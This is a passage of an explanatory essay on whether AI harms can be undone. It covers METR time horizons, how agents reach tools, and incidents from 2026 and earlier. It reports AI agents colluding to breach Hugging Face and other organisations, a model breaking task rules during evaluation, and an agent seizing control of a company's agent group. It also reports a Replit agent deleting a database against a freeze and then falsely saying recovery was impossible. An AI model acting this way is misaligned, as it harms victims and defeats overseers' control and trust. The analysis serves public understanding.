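The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned option value into a rule for governments. The precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties, holds roughly that regulators need not wait for proof of harm before they act. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed a narrower version, the irreversible-harm precautionary principle. Under this principle, regulators who do not know how likely or how large an irreversible harm would be should be willing to pay a reasonable price, as with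 insurance, for the option of preventing it later.

Sunstein is better known as a critic of the precautionary principle. He argued that in its strongest form it forbids everything, including precaution. A government that delays a new medicine to avoid unknown side effects exposes patients to the disease for longer, and some of them will die. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. People often overlook these losses because they focus on only one danger.

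Irreversibility doesn't remove this problem, because every choice is irreversible in the sense that lost time cannot be recovered. Every fatal accident is also irreversible, and a principle that applied to each of them would offer no guidance. Sunstein therefore wanted regulators to ask how large the irreversible loss is and what it would cost to avoid it. Precautions can also be irreversible. A company that spends a billion pounds on safety equipment cannot get the money back if the danger turns out to be imaginary, so uncertainty can also be a reason to delay the precaution.

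The worked example can include this objection. Suppose the technology would save lives in the first period, making its use then worth 20 instead of 10. Irreversible use is now worth 20 + 9 − 15 = 14, while waiting is still worth 9, so delay would be a mistake. Going ahead is better whenever the first period's benefit is greater than 15, the average damage that waiting avoids.

Delaying AI can also cause irreversible losses, but this doesn't fully answer people who worry about AI, because the two losses may differ enormously in size. Delaying a useful AI system by a year means losing a year of its benefits, but the later benefits are still to come. Some patients would die during that year, and their deaths would be as permanent as any that AI might cause. Human extinction, however, would end all the benefits and any chance to correct mistakes. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility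 therefore has good reason to accept a harmful delay if it would make extinction less likely. That reason doesn't apply to someone whose worst fear is a wave of scams, even though some victims would never get their money back.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* separates justifications for precaution based on practical rationality, which include option value, from moral ones based on harm, justice and rights. The moral justifications help identify which parts of dread are good reasons for caution. People dread risks that others impose on them, and it seems worse to endanger somebody who never agreed to it than to endanger yourself. They also dread risks that are unfairly shared, and strangers can fairly object when they bear the danger while a company takes the profits. Lack of scientific knowledge can also be a reason for caution if more knowledge is coming.

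Dread is a weaker reason to judge the risk of AI as high. It shows that a person is distressed, which matters in its own right, but it isn't evidence that the danger is great. Newness is weaker still, since every safe technology was once new. A person who says that AI harm "cannot be undone" may have any of these reasons in mind, and a rating on a seven-point scale will not show which.

### Organisms that nobody could recall

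People had much the same argument about genetic engineering. Critics complained that nobody could recall a released organism, and they meant it literally, because a living thing can reproduce and keep spreading after its makers have changed their minds.

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that moved genes from one organism to another. Many people praised them at first. As the debate went on, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and participants often forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The scientists who had raised the alarm became targets of anger. The psychology of dread would predict this reaction whether or not the warning was right.

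The scientists' own solution was closer to option value. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. For some experiments they would use bacteria weakened so much that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The scientists did not have to know how dangerous an escape would be, because an escaped bacterium would probably die. The pause was useful mainly because it gave them time to arrange this.

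Genetically modified crops brought the question to the wider public. Claire Marris and colleagues held group discussions in five European countries for *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001). Participants asked, among other things, whether anyone had seriously examined the long-term and irreversible consequences, and who. They expected surprises, and doubted that the authorities would admit to them or be ready for them. Many officials had assumed that the public wanted zero risk, but participants did not demand this.

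These participants had a reason for their doubts. During the 1990s, British ministers assured the public that beef was safe, but it later emerged that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle infected with BSE. Klinke and Renn use BSE as their best example of a Pythia risk. An official's past mistake about beef is evidence of how officials behave when they don't know, though not that a modified tomato is dangerous. If officials are slow to admit a problem, people will learn the truth late or not at all, and the worked example shows how much that matters.

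Later events showed that "it cannot be recalled" was true of some modified plants and not of others, and that a release can be irreversible without doing much harm. In 2000, people discovered that StarLink, a modified maize approved in the United States only for animal feed and industrial use, had got into taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of food products, and traces of the maize dwindled over the following years. Maize survives only where people sow it, so they could largely get rid of StarLink by not planting it. By contrast, a modified grass for golf courses escaped from fields in Oregon in the early 2000s and was still growing wild many years later, because this grass spreads without being sown. It is a nuisance to farmers because it resists a common weedkiller, but it has been nothing like a catastrophe.

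Gene drives allow a more direct test of whether people care about being able to stop something. A gene drive is an engineered stretch of DNA that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population, for example to wipe out an insect pest. Scientists have proposed versions that would die out after a while or stay within one area.

For *Does the U.S. Public Support Using Gene Drives in Agriculture?* (2019), Michael Jones, Jason Delborne and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,018 American adults about gene drives whose spread could be limited and drives whose spread could not. Support was 22 percentage points higher for the limited drives, and opposition was 19 points lower. Whether the spread could be limited made more difference than whether the target was a native species. Even among people who looked for food labelled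 as free of genetic modification, more supported the limited drives than opposed them.

This comes closer than the psychometric ratings to showing that people respond to permanence, because the technology stayed the same while the ability to contain it changed. But a drive that stays in one valley also affects fewer places, so some respondents may have cared more about its reach than about whether anybody could stop it. Their preference still matches the conclusion of the worked example, and they were willing to accept an unfamiliar technology on the right terms. The same design would work for AI if a pollster described two equally capable models, only one of which its developer could withdraw.

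## Is AI growing as fast, and connected as widely, as people think?

The first two claims in the public worry are that AI is improving quickly and that it is widely connected. How much caution AI deserves depends partly on whether they are true. Researchers can measure the speed of improvement, at least roughly. Checking how widely AI is connected means looking at which tools and permissions AI systems have.

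### How METR measures progress

The best-known evidence on how fast AI is growing is a chart by METR, a non-profit. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is fading or accelerating. METR hires skilled people to do many tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates each agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person.

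METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, because it is the length at which the agent should succeed four times out of five. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours. This does not mean that the agent can work by itself for two hours, and when it succeeds it is usually several times faster than the person.

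In a table published in January, METR (2026) put the time horizon of the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, at three and a half minutes. The horizon was one hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 5 hours 20 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

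The rate of growth depends on where the calculation starts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January figures show the same rate for the whole period, but faster growth recently, with a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the slowest of these rates multiplies the horizon by about 3 and the fastest by about 17. The shorter periods include fewer models, so one unusual result can affect the rate more.

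The measurements are least certain for the best models. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable, because the set has too few tasks that the newest models fail.

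Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model breaking task rules more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a broader measure that combines the results of many tests into one score, taking into account how hard each test is. Epoch put GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. Epoch estimates that scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rate has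 been 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

A point on this index has no everyday meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody has a scale for AI ability on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree does on a thermometer. A small rise in a test score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Hours are easier to picture than index points, but they have the same problem. Going from one minute to two and going from eight hours to sixteen are both doublings, but there is no obvious reason to think they are equally large improvements.

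ECI and METR's time horizon roughly agree. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives a doubling time of about four months for METR's original chart. This match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the rule of thumb comes from comparing the same models on both measures.

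### Is progress speeding up?

METR staff worked at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, but called that figure very uncertain too.

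Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR also acknowledged that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison.

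Analysts also disagree about what caused the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve very quickly without the world's best models improving any faster than before.

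Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress across the industry had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can automatically check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

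### Where AI is still much less capable

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks that its own staff give them. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended greatly on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

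These are large improvements over seven months, though the employees may also have changed which tasks they handed over. But OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of three-hour tasks, while an agent with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks should have little trouble with work of that length. Naam calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on much shorter tasks, of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

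Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI estimates the time its own researchers, who already know the code, would need. A job that takes a newcomer ten hours might take an insider one. Naam accepts that this could account for a tenfold difference, but he finds 33-fold and 41-fold gaps between the real tasks and the horizons implied by the newest models' ECI scores. The rest is probably because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic way to tell whether the agent has succeeded, and few jobs do.

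In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that these include much longer tasks and some that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

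AI has quickly become very capable at work that a computer can check, but much less so at work that needs judgement. The fast-growing abilities still include a worrying one, breaking into computer systems, because this is a software task and it is usually obvious whether an attempt has worked.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR's chart covers only software. These are good objections to the claim that the chart shows AI can replace office workers, since no employer would keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. They are weaker objections to the worry about harm, because a criminal can tell an agent to try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 97%.

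In practice, trying again helps less than this. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its horizon, which METR then put at a little over two hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the last group.

### Did the public expect this?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies predictions, published forecasts in June 2026 of the best 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast from the public was 3 hours. METR's chart had passed that on 8 May, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared on it at 3 hours 6 minutes. (Naam puts the same model at 4 hours.)

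The measurements are too rough for the extra six minutes to matter, but the forecast for December came true in May. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every four months, it would be close to 12 hours by the end of the year, about four times what the public expected.

People tend to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially, and the answers were usually far too low. It is easy to make the same mistake with METR's figures. The 50% horizon rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. Someone who expects it to rise by the same amount in the next nine months will predict 9 hours 40 minutes, but growth by the same factor would take it past 28 hours.

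But this bias may not explain the public's forecast. Most people have never seen METR's chart, and someone who doesn't know the current horizon can easily guess too low without misjudging its growth. If Naam's estimates are right, the three-hour figure would also be far too high as a forecast for real work at OpenAI or Google. People who judge AI by what it does at their own workplace may have a better idea of how useful it is now than they would get from the chart.

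People can think AI is advancing too fast, as nearly two-thirds of Americans do, and still underestimate how fast it is advancing. A slight majority told Quinnipiac that AI had advanced faster than they expected, so many people seem to know that they have underestimated it before.

### How a model's text becomes an action

Pollsters do not seem to have asked people what they think an AI system can reach, so the everyday claim that AI is "connected to everything" is harder to compare with public belief. An example can show where the connection begins and who can limit it. Suppose somebody asks an AI assistant to order printer ink.

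1. The assistant's software sends the model the request, together with a list of tools and instructions for asking to use each one.
2. The model produces text that names a tool, such as a product search, and the words to search for.
3. The software recognises the name, runs the search and sends the results back to the model as more text.
4. The model produces text that asks to buy a particular cartridge. At this point the software may stop and ask the user to confirm.
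5. If the user agrees, the software sends the order to the shop with the user's payment details, and the bank approves or refuses the payment.

If the developer had left the payment tool off the list, the model could still have produced the same request in step 4, but nothing would have happened.

Several things can limit what such a system does. The developer chooses its tools, and the user decides which accounts to link and can often require their own approval before each action. The system's password or digital key may allow it to read a calendar but not change it. A firewall can block connections to most of the internet, and the shop and the bank have their own checks.

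Telling a model what not to do is a weaker limit than restricting what it can do. If the user writes "never spend more than £50", the instruction becomes part of the text the model receives, and the model will usually follow it. A payment card with a £50 limit works even if the model doesn't. When a company assures the public that its agent "will not" do something, it matters a great deal whether the company has instructed the agent not to do it or made it unable to.

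### Three systems with very different reach

The table compares three typical cases, though individual products vary.

| | Consumer chatbot | Coding agent on someone's computer | Model under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical tools | Web search, uploaded files, perhaps a linked email account | The user's files, a command line and the internet | Whatever the test requires, often a command line |
| Whose access it uses | The company's, plus any accounts the user links | The user's own | The test environment's |
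| Main limit | The company chooses the tools and can withdraw them | The software asks the user to approve actions | The sandbox |
| How the limit can fail | The user links an account without realising how much it contains | The user approves everything, or turns the questions off | Somebody sets up the sandbox wrongly |

The kind of AI most people use is a chatbot with web search, and its access is clearly restricted. It can read public pages, as anyone with a browser can, but it cannot read a stranger's medical records or move money between other people's accounts, because those systems require a login, as they do for everyone.

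A coding agent is much closer to what the public imagines. If its user turns off approval requests, it can delete any file the user could delete and send anything the user could send. It doesn't have access to everything, but it may have all of the user's access, which at work could include customers' data or the company's website.

Even users who keep some control may not be able to watch what their agents do. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agents at OpenAI went from about four hours of work per researcher per day to about 46. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at a time, and over a tenth ran at least 16. A person cannot follow 16 agents closely, whatever the settings are. People still step in often on harder tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road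 to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed a person to intervene at least once.

The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #196* that purchases by AI agents increased 80-fold in three months, but they started from such a tiny base that they are still too rare to affect the economy as a whole.

Testers want to know the worst that a model could do, so they often give it difficult and even harmful tasks, and may remove some of its safeguards first. For its June evaluation, METR received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the ordinary one. Models under test are supposed to be inside a sandbox, but if a model like the railfree one gets out, there may be little else to restrain it.

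All of these limits also depend on other systems being secure. An agent that is good at hacking can reach systems that nobody meant to connect it to. This closely links the claims about speed and connection, because each improvement in a model's ability to break into systems increases what it could reach, even if its developer never adds another tool.

### When agents reached systems they should not have

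During 2026 this stopped being hypothetical. The table shows four cases in which AI agents reached outside systems without authorisation.

| What the agents reached | When | Who found out | Time until known | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | Anthropic, which announced it on 30 July | Three to four months from the earliest case to the announcement | Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests |
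| The Medicare portal in Australia | 18 June | The Australian government, on 10 September | 84 days | — |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Three days from the end of the attack to the announcement, and seven to the tracing | OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and paused some training for two weeks |
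| An outside chatbot (an agent that OpenAI was training) | 20 September | OpenAI, which reported it by 25 September | At most five days | OpenAI stopped the training run and paused further work with its most capable models |

While OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR, which investigated afterwards, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. If so, AI agents can attack a company without the hatred of humanity shown in films.

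Help Net Security reports that OpenAI shut down the training service on 20 July after discovering that agents had compromised the company's own research infrastructure too. Some training resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stayed on hold for two weeks.

Three Anthropic models, one of which the company used only internally, breached real organisations during tests that were set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. This is one of the few figures for how far harm from such an incident spread beyond the first victim. The number is small, but the next piece of software might run on many more systems.

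Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites during the summer, though "probed" may mean only that they looked for a way in. Google's Gemini models caused further breaches during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, counted 122 runs in which agents overstepped their authorisation. A run is a single attempt at a task, and METR needs about 1,000 of them to measure one model's horizon, so the count does not mean there were 122 separate victims.

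The clearest case since October happened inside one company's systems. In late November, thezvi passed on an account by Sy Campos, whose company runs a group of agents. Campos wrote that an agent based on OpenAI's Astra 6.2 took over the group, froze the agent in charge and locked a co-founder out of the main program he used to control the group. The only source is Campos's post, and nobody seems to have confirmed it independently. If the account is accurate, the company briefly lost control, in the everyday sense, of agents that their owners had deliberately connected.

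Most of these agents were in training or under test when they misbehaved, and few if any were ordinary consumer chatbots. This is partly because developers test their most capable models before releasing them and may ask them to attempt break-ins. But developers also keep detailed records of tests, while an agent that did something similar from a private computer might leave far fewer traces. The lack of such cases is therefore only weak evidence that they don't happen. Anthropic has since published Siren, a test of whether agents can or will try to escape from 26 sandboxes.

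The delays partly support the claim that nobody would notice in time. The attack on Hugging Face was over before the company announced it, and OpenAI, which was running the test, took another four days to realise that its own agents were responsible. The Australian government went 84 days without knowing. Somebody else may have known for part of that time without telling the government, in which case the problem was slow reporting as well as slow detection.

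The table can also include only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, so the typical delay may well be longer than these cases suggest.

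## Once harm has spread, what can be undone?

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but about 8.5 million Windows machines had already crashed, and many would not start again until a technician repaired them by hand. Nearly all were working again within about ten days. By then airlines had cancelled thousands of flights, and repairing the computers could not undo the harm to passengers who had missed weddings and funerals.

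The CrowdStrike outage did not involve AI, but it shows why "can it be undone?" is several questions. CrowdStrike stopped the cause in just over an hour, but repairing the damage took days. The computers could be returned to their state before the update, but the disruption to passengers' travel could not be undone.

### What switching off means

When a company runs a model on its own machines, it can switch the model off fairly easily. Engineers can stop accepting requests, end running programs and cancel the digital keys that give agents access to other systems. They can also restore an older version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that it praised obviously bad plans. OpenAI began bringing back the old version within days. Users didn't have to uninstall anything because the model had never been on their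 computers.

The company still has to know that something is wrong, and OpenAI at first did not know when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Switching the model off also may not stop everything it started. A program that an agent started on somebody else's server keeps running until somebody finds it.

Customers who depend on a model also suffer when it disappears. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes an outage at an AI companion service. Posts on a user forum rose to more than 30 times the hourly average, and many people described anxiety, depression or restlessness during such outages. A hospital whose appointments system depended on a model would have an even better reason to object. The more people rely on a model, the longer its maker is likely to hesitate to shut it down, even if the switch works perfectly.

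Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but people kept sharing their copies.

The release of an open AI model is irreversible. Each owner can switch off their own copy, but an owner who wants to use it for crime won't. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and cheaply, and that developers find this hard to prevent. Computing companies can still limit the harm by turning away customers they suspect, and software makers can do so by fixing the weaknesses that the model might help someone exploit.

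Keeping a model's weights private may only delay the spread of its abilities. In late 2025, open models were four to eight months behind the best private ones, depending on the test. The institute calls the time gained by protecting the best models an "adaptation buffer". Even a few months can help a lot if defenders use them to prepare for an ability before criminals can use it cheaply.

Software that copies itself is harder to stop than a hosted model, because each copy can make more. People have to clean every machine and close the weakness that let the program in, or it may return from a machine somebody missed. The institute found that AI models were improving at simplified versions of some tasks needed to copy themselves across the internet, but judged them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions then. It tested models released up to October 2025, so its judgement may not hold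 for the much more capable models of late 2026.

### What people can usually get back

The table covers seven kinds of harm. The times are rough, and individual cases vary a great deal.

| Harm | What people can recover | Who can do it | How fast | Cost, or what stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Everything in the last separate copy | The owner or the hosting company | Minutes to weeks | Storage for copies, and any work done since the last one |
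| Stolen money | Often the full sum | Banks and insurers | Days to months | The loss moves to banks, insurers and their customers |
| Compromised software | Clean, working machines | The software's maker and every user | Days to many months | Staff time, and any secrets the attackers took |
| Leaked personal data | Safe accounts and cards, but not secrecy | Banks, websites and the victim | Minutes to days for a password or card | Secrets stay exposed |
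| Fake intimate images | Removal from large websites | The websites, usually after a complaint | Hours to days | Copies elsewhere, and the victim's distress |
| Injury and death | Sometimes health, never a life | Doctors | Weeks to years | Treatment, lasting disability, bereavement |
| Lost skills and dependence | Usually the skill, while somebody can still teach it | Workers and employers | Months to years | Retraining, and worse work in the meantime |

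### Data, money and software

The best-known case of an AI agent destroying data ended with the data restored. In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. Although he had ordered a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). When Lemkin asked whether he could use a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, the agent told him this was impossible because every version of the database was gone.

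LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces a post in which Lemkin wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Other accounts of the recovery differ. Fortune says he recovered the data "manually", while California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* says he was unable to roll back the changes. But the same article also reports that Replit's chief executive said the company had backups. Lemkin's post is the best evidence that the rollback worked, since he was furious with Replit and had no reason to understate the damage.

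Lemkin could also have found the answer in Replit's instructions for new users, which already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data* (2025) reported that Replit offered Lemkin a refund and began separating the databases that agents experiment on from the live ones.

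The agent's false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data that was still there. People who assume that AI damage is always permanent risk giving up on things they could recover.

Replit's customers had saved versions because the company made them automatically. Somebody who runs an agent on their own computer may have none. The software writer Vanlightly describes how, a few days later, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was just trying it out. Large organisations can be careless too. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, and the government had no copy elsewhere. Whether deleted data can be recovered depends mostly on whether its owner had backed it up, and hardly at all on whether an AI agent, a thief or a fire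 destroyed it.

Money is easier to replace than data, because a bank can refund a victim without catching the thief or recovering the stolen money. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues, and sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (roughly £20 million) in 15 transfers. A bank can freeze such payments only before the thieves move the money on, which they try to do quickly.

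After that, the victim's chances of getting the money back depend on the law. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a payment, up to £85,000 and usually within five working days. The rule covers only individuals, charities and very small businesses, so it would not have helped Arup even if the fraud had taken place in Britain. It also excludes payments abroad.

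Compromised software takes longer to put right. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed them. Nobody raised the alarm for about nine months. SolarWinds could publish clean versions within days, but the attackers had used the code to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, where they might have left other ways in. These victims had to search their networks and sometimes rebuild parts of them. They could get trustworthy machines back, but the attackers still knew what was in the emails they had read. The harmful software that one of Anthropic's models published in 2026 reached far fewer systems, so its victims probably had much less to search.

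### Secrets, pictures and lives

A leak can be a nuisance or a lifelong problem, depending on what gets out. In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and last four digits of the payment cards of 1.2% of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the fault. Anyone worried about a card could get a new one within days.

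A leaked medical history can't be replaced with a new one. In 2020 a blackmailer who had stolen the records of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company with tens of thousands of patients, put therapy notes online and demanded money from the patients. A court sent a man to prison for it in 2024, but it could not make everyone who had downloaded the notes delete them.

Conversations with AI are becoming more like those notes. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain by the UK AI Security Institute, a third had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the previous year. If their chats leaked, the company running the chatbot could fix the security flaw the same day, but that wouldn't help the people whose chats were already out.

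Fake intimate images spread in the same way. In January 2024 somebody posted AI-generated sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift on X, and one post got more than 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before X removed it. Victims who are not famous usually have more trouble getting a website's attention. American law now requires platforms to take down such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The StopNCII service makes a digital fingerprint of a picture on the victim's own device. Participating websites can use the fingerprint to block copies, but other websites can go on showing them.

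A victim can truthfully deny a fake, unlike a real secret. This may save her job, but it will do little to ease the humiliation of knowing that colleagues have seen the fake.

Death is the clearest example of harm that neither a quick response nor compensation can undo. In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber suspended its tests and reached a settlement with her family within two weeks.

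Injuries vary more in how far they can be undone. A 60-year-old American who wanted to give up table salt consulted ChatGPT, then replaced the salt with sodium bromide, which is poisonous in the amounts he was eating. After three months he arrived at a hospital with paranoia and hallucinations, and three weeks later he was well enough to leave. The doctors who described the case in 2025 had not seen his conversation with ChatGPT, so it is unclear what advice it gave him.

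The claim that harm cannot be undone is therefore well founded for deaths, many serious injuries and exposed secrets, and partly for intimate images. It is much weaker for data and money. Exposure is also the harm that spread makes permanent, because a secret becomes irretrievable as copies of it circulate. A harmful program can spread too, but the thousandth computer it infects is as repairable as the first.

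### Skills that fade

Some harm builds up too slowly for anyone to call it an incident. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared bowel examinations at four Polish clinics from before and after doctors started using AI to help spot growths. When working without AI, the doctors found potentially precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain some of the drop. It also did not test whether the doctors would recover their skill with practice.

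Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that heavy reliance on AI leaves people less able to manage without it, and organisations vulnerable when it is unavailable. They call this "AI lock-in". At least one company has found a way out. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and Klarna started hiring people again.

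Klarna could change course because many people still knew how to answer customers' questions, and a newcomer can learn the job in weeks. A hospital whose doctors had stopped reading scans ten years earlier would have to find somebody to teach the next generation. It could recover the skill from textbooks and doctors in other countries, but this would take several years, and patients would get worse care in the meantime.

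### How much early discovery saves

The public worries about harm that spreads before anyone notices it. Suppose a harmful program starts on one computer and the number of affected computers doubles every hour. After ten hours, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If somebody had discovered and stopped the program after five hours, there would have been 2⁵, or 32, which is 1/32 as many.

Halving the delay reduces the number of affected computers to its square root, so it protects more computers when the original delay is longer. Discovering the program after 10 hours instead of 20 would reduce the total from 1,048,576 to 1,024. This is a good argument for spending money on detection.

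Real programs don't keep doubling. The Morris worm of 1988 could infect only two types of computer running certain versions of Unix. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines was a guess based on a tenth of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. A program that doubled every hour would pass 6,000 machines in under 13 hours. It would then have to slow down, because more and more of its attempts would reach computers that it had already infected or could not infect.

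The number of infected computers also leaves out some of the damage. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, so the load on the same machines kept growing. It did not destroy files, though. Programmers at several universities analyzed it and sent out fixes within about a day, and owners who cleaned their machines generally got everything back. The court that heard Morris's appeal put the cost per site at anywhere from $200 to more than $53,000.

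During the first night, a friend of Morris anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm. Hardly anybody received them in time, because the network was overloaded and many sites had sensibly disconnected to protect themselves.

Unlike the harm in the example, WannaCry was obvious to its victims straight away. It struck on 12 May 2017, encrypting the files on a computer and displaying a demand for money. It still reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the program tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address for about $10 to track the infections, not knowing that a copy of WannaCry shut itself down if the address answered. The spread collapsed within hours.

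Hutchins had stopped WannaCry almost by accident, but the files it had already locked stayed locked. Owners with backups could restore them, but most others could not. English hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. The program did not disappear either, and in August 2018 a variant shut down factories at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC after staff connected a new machine without checking it for viruses.

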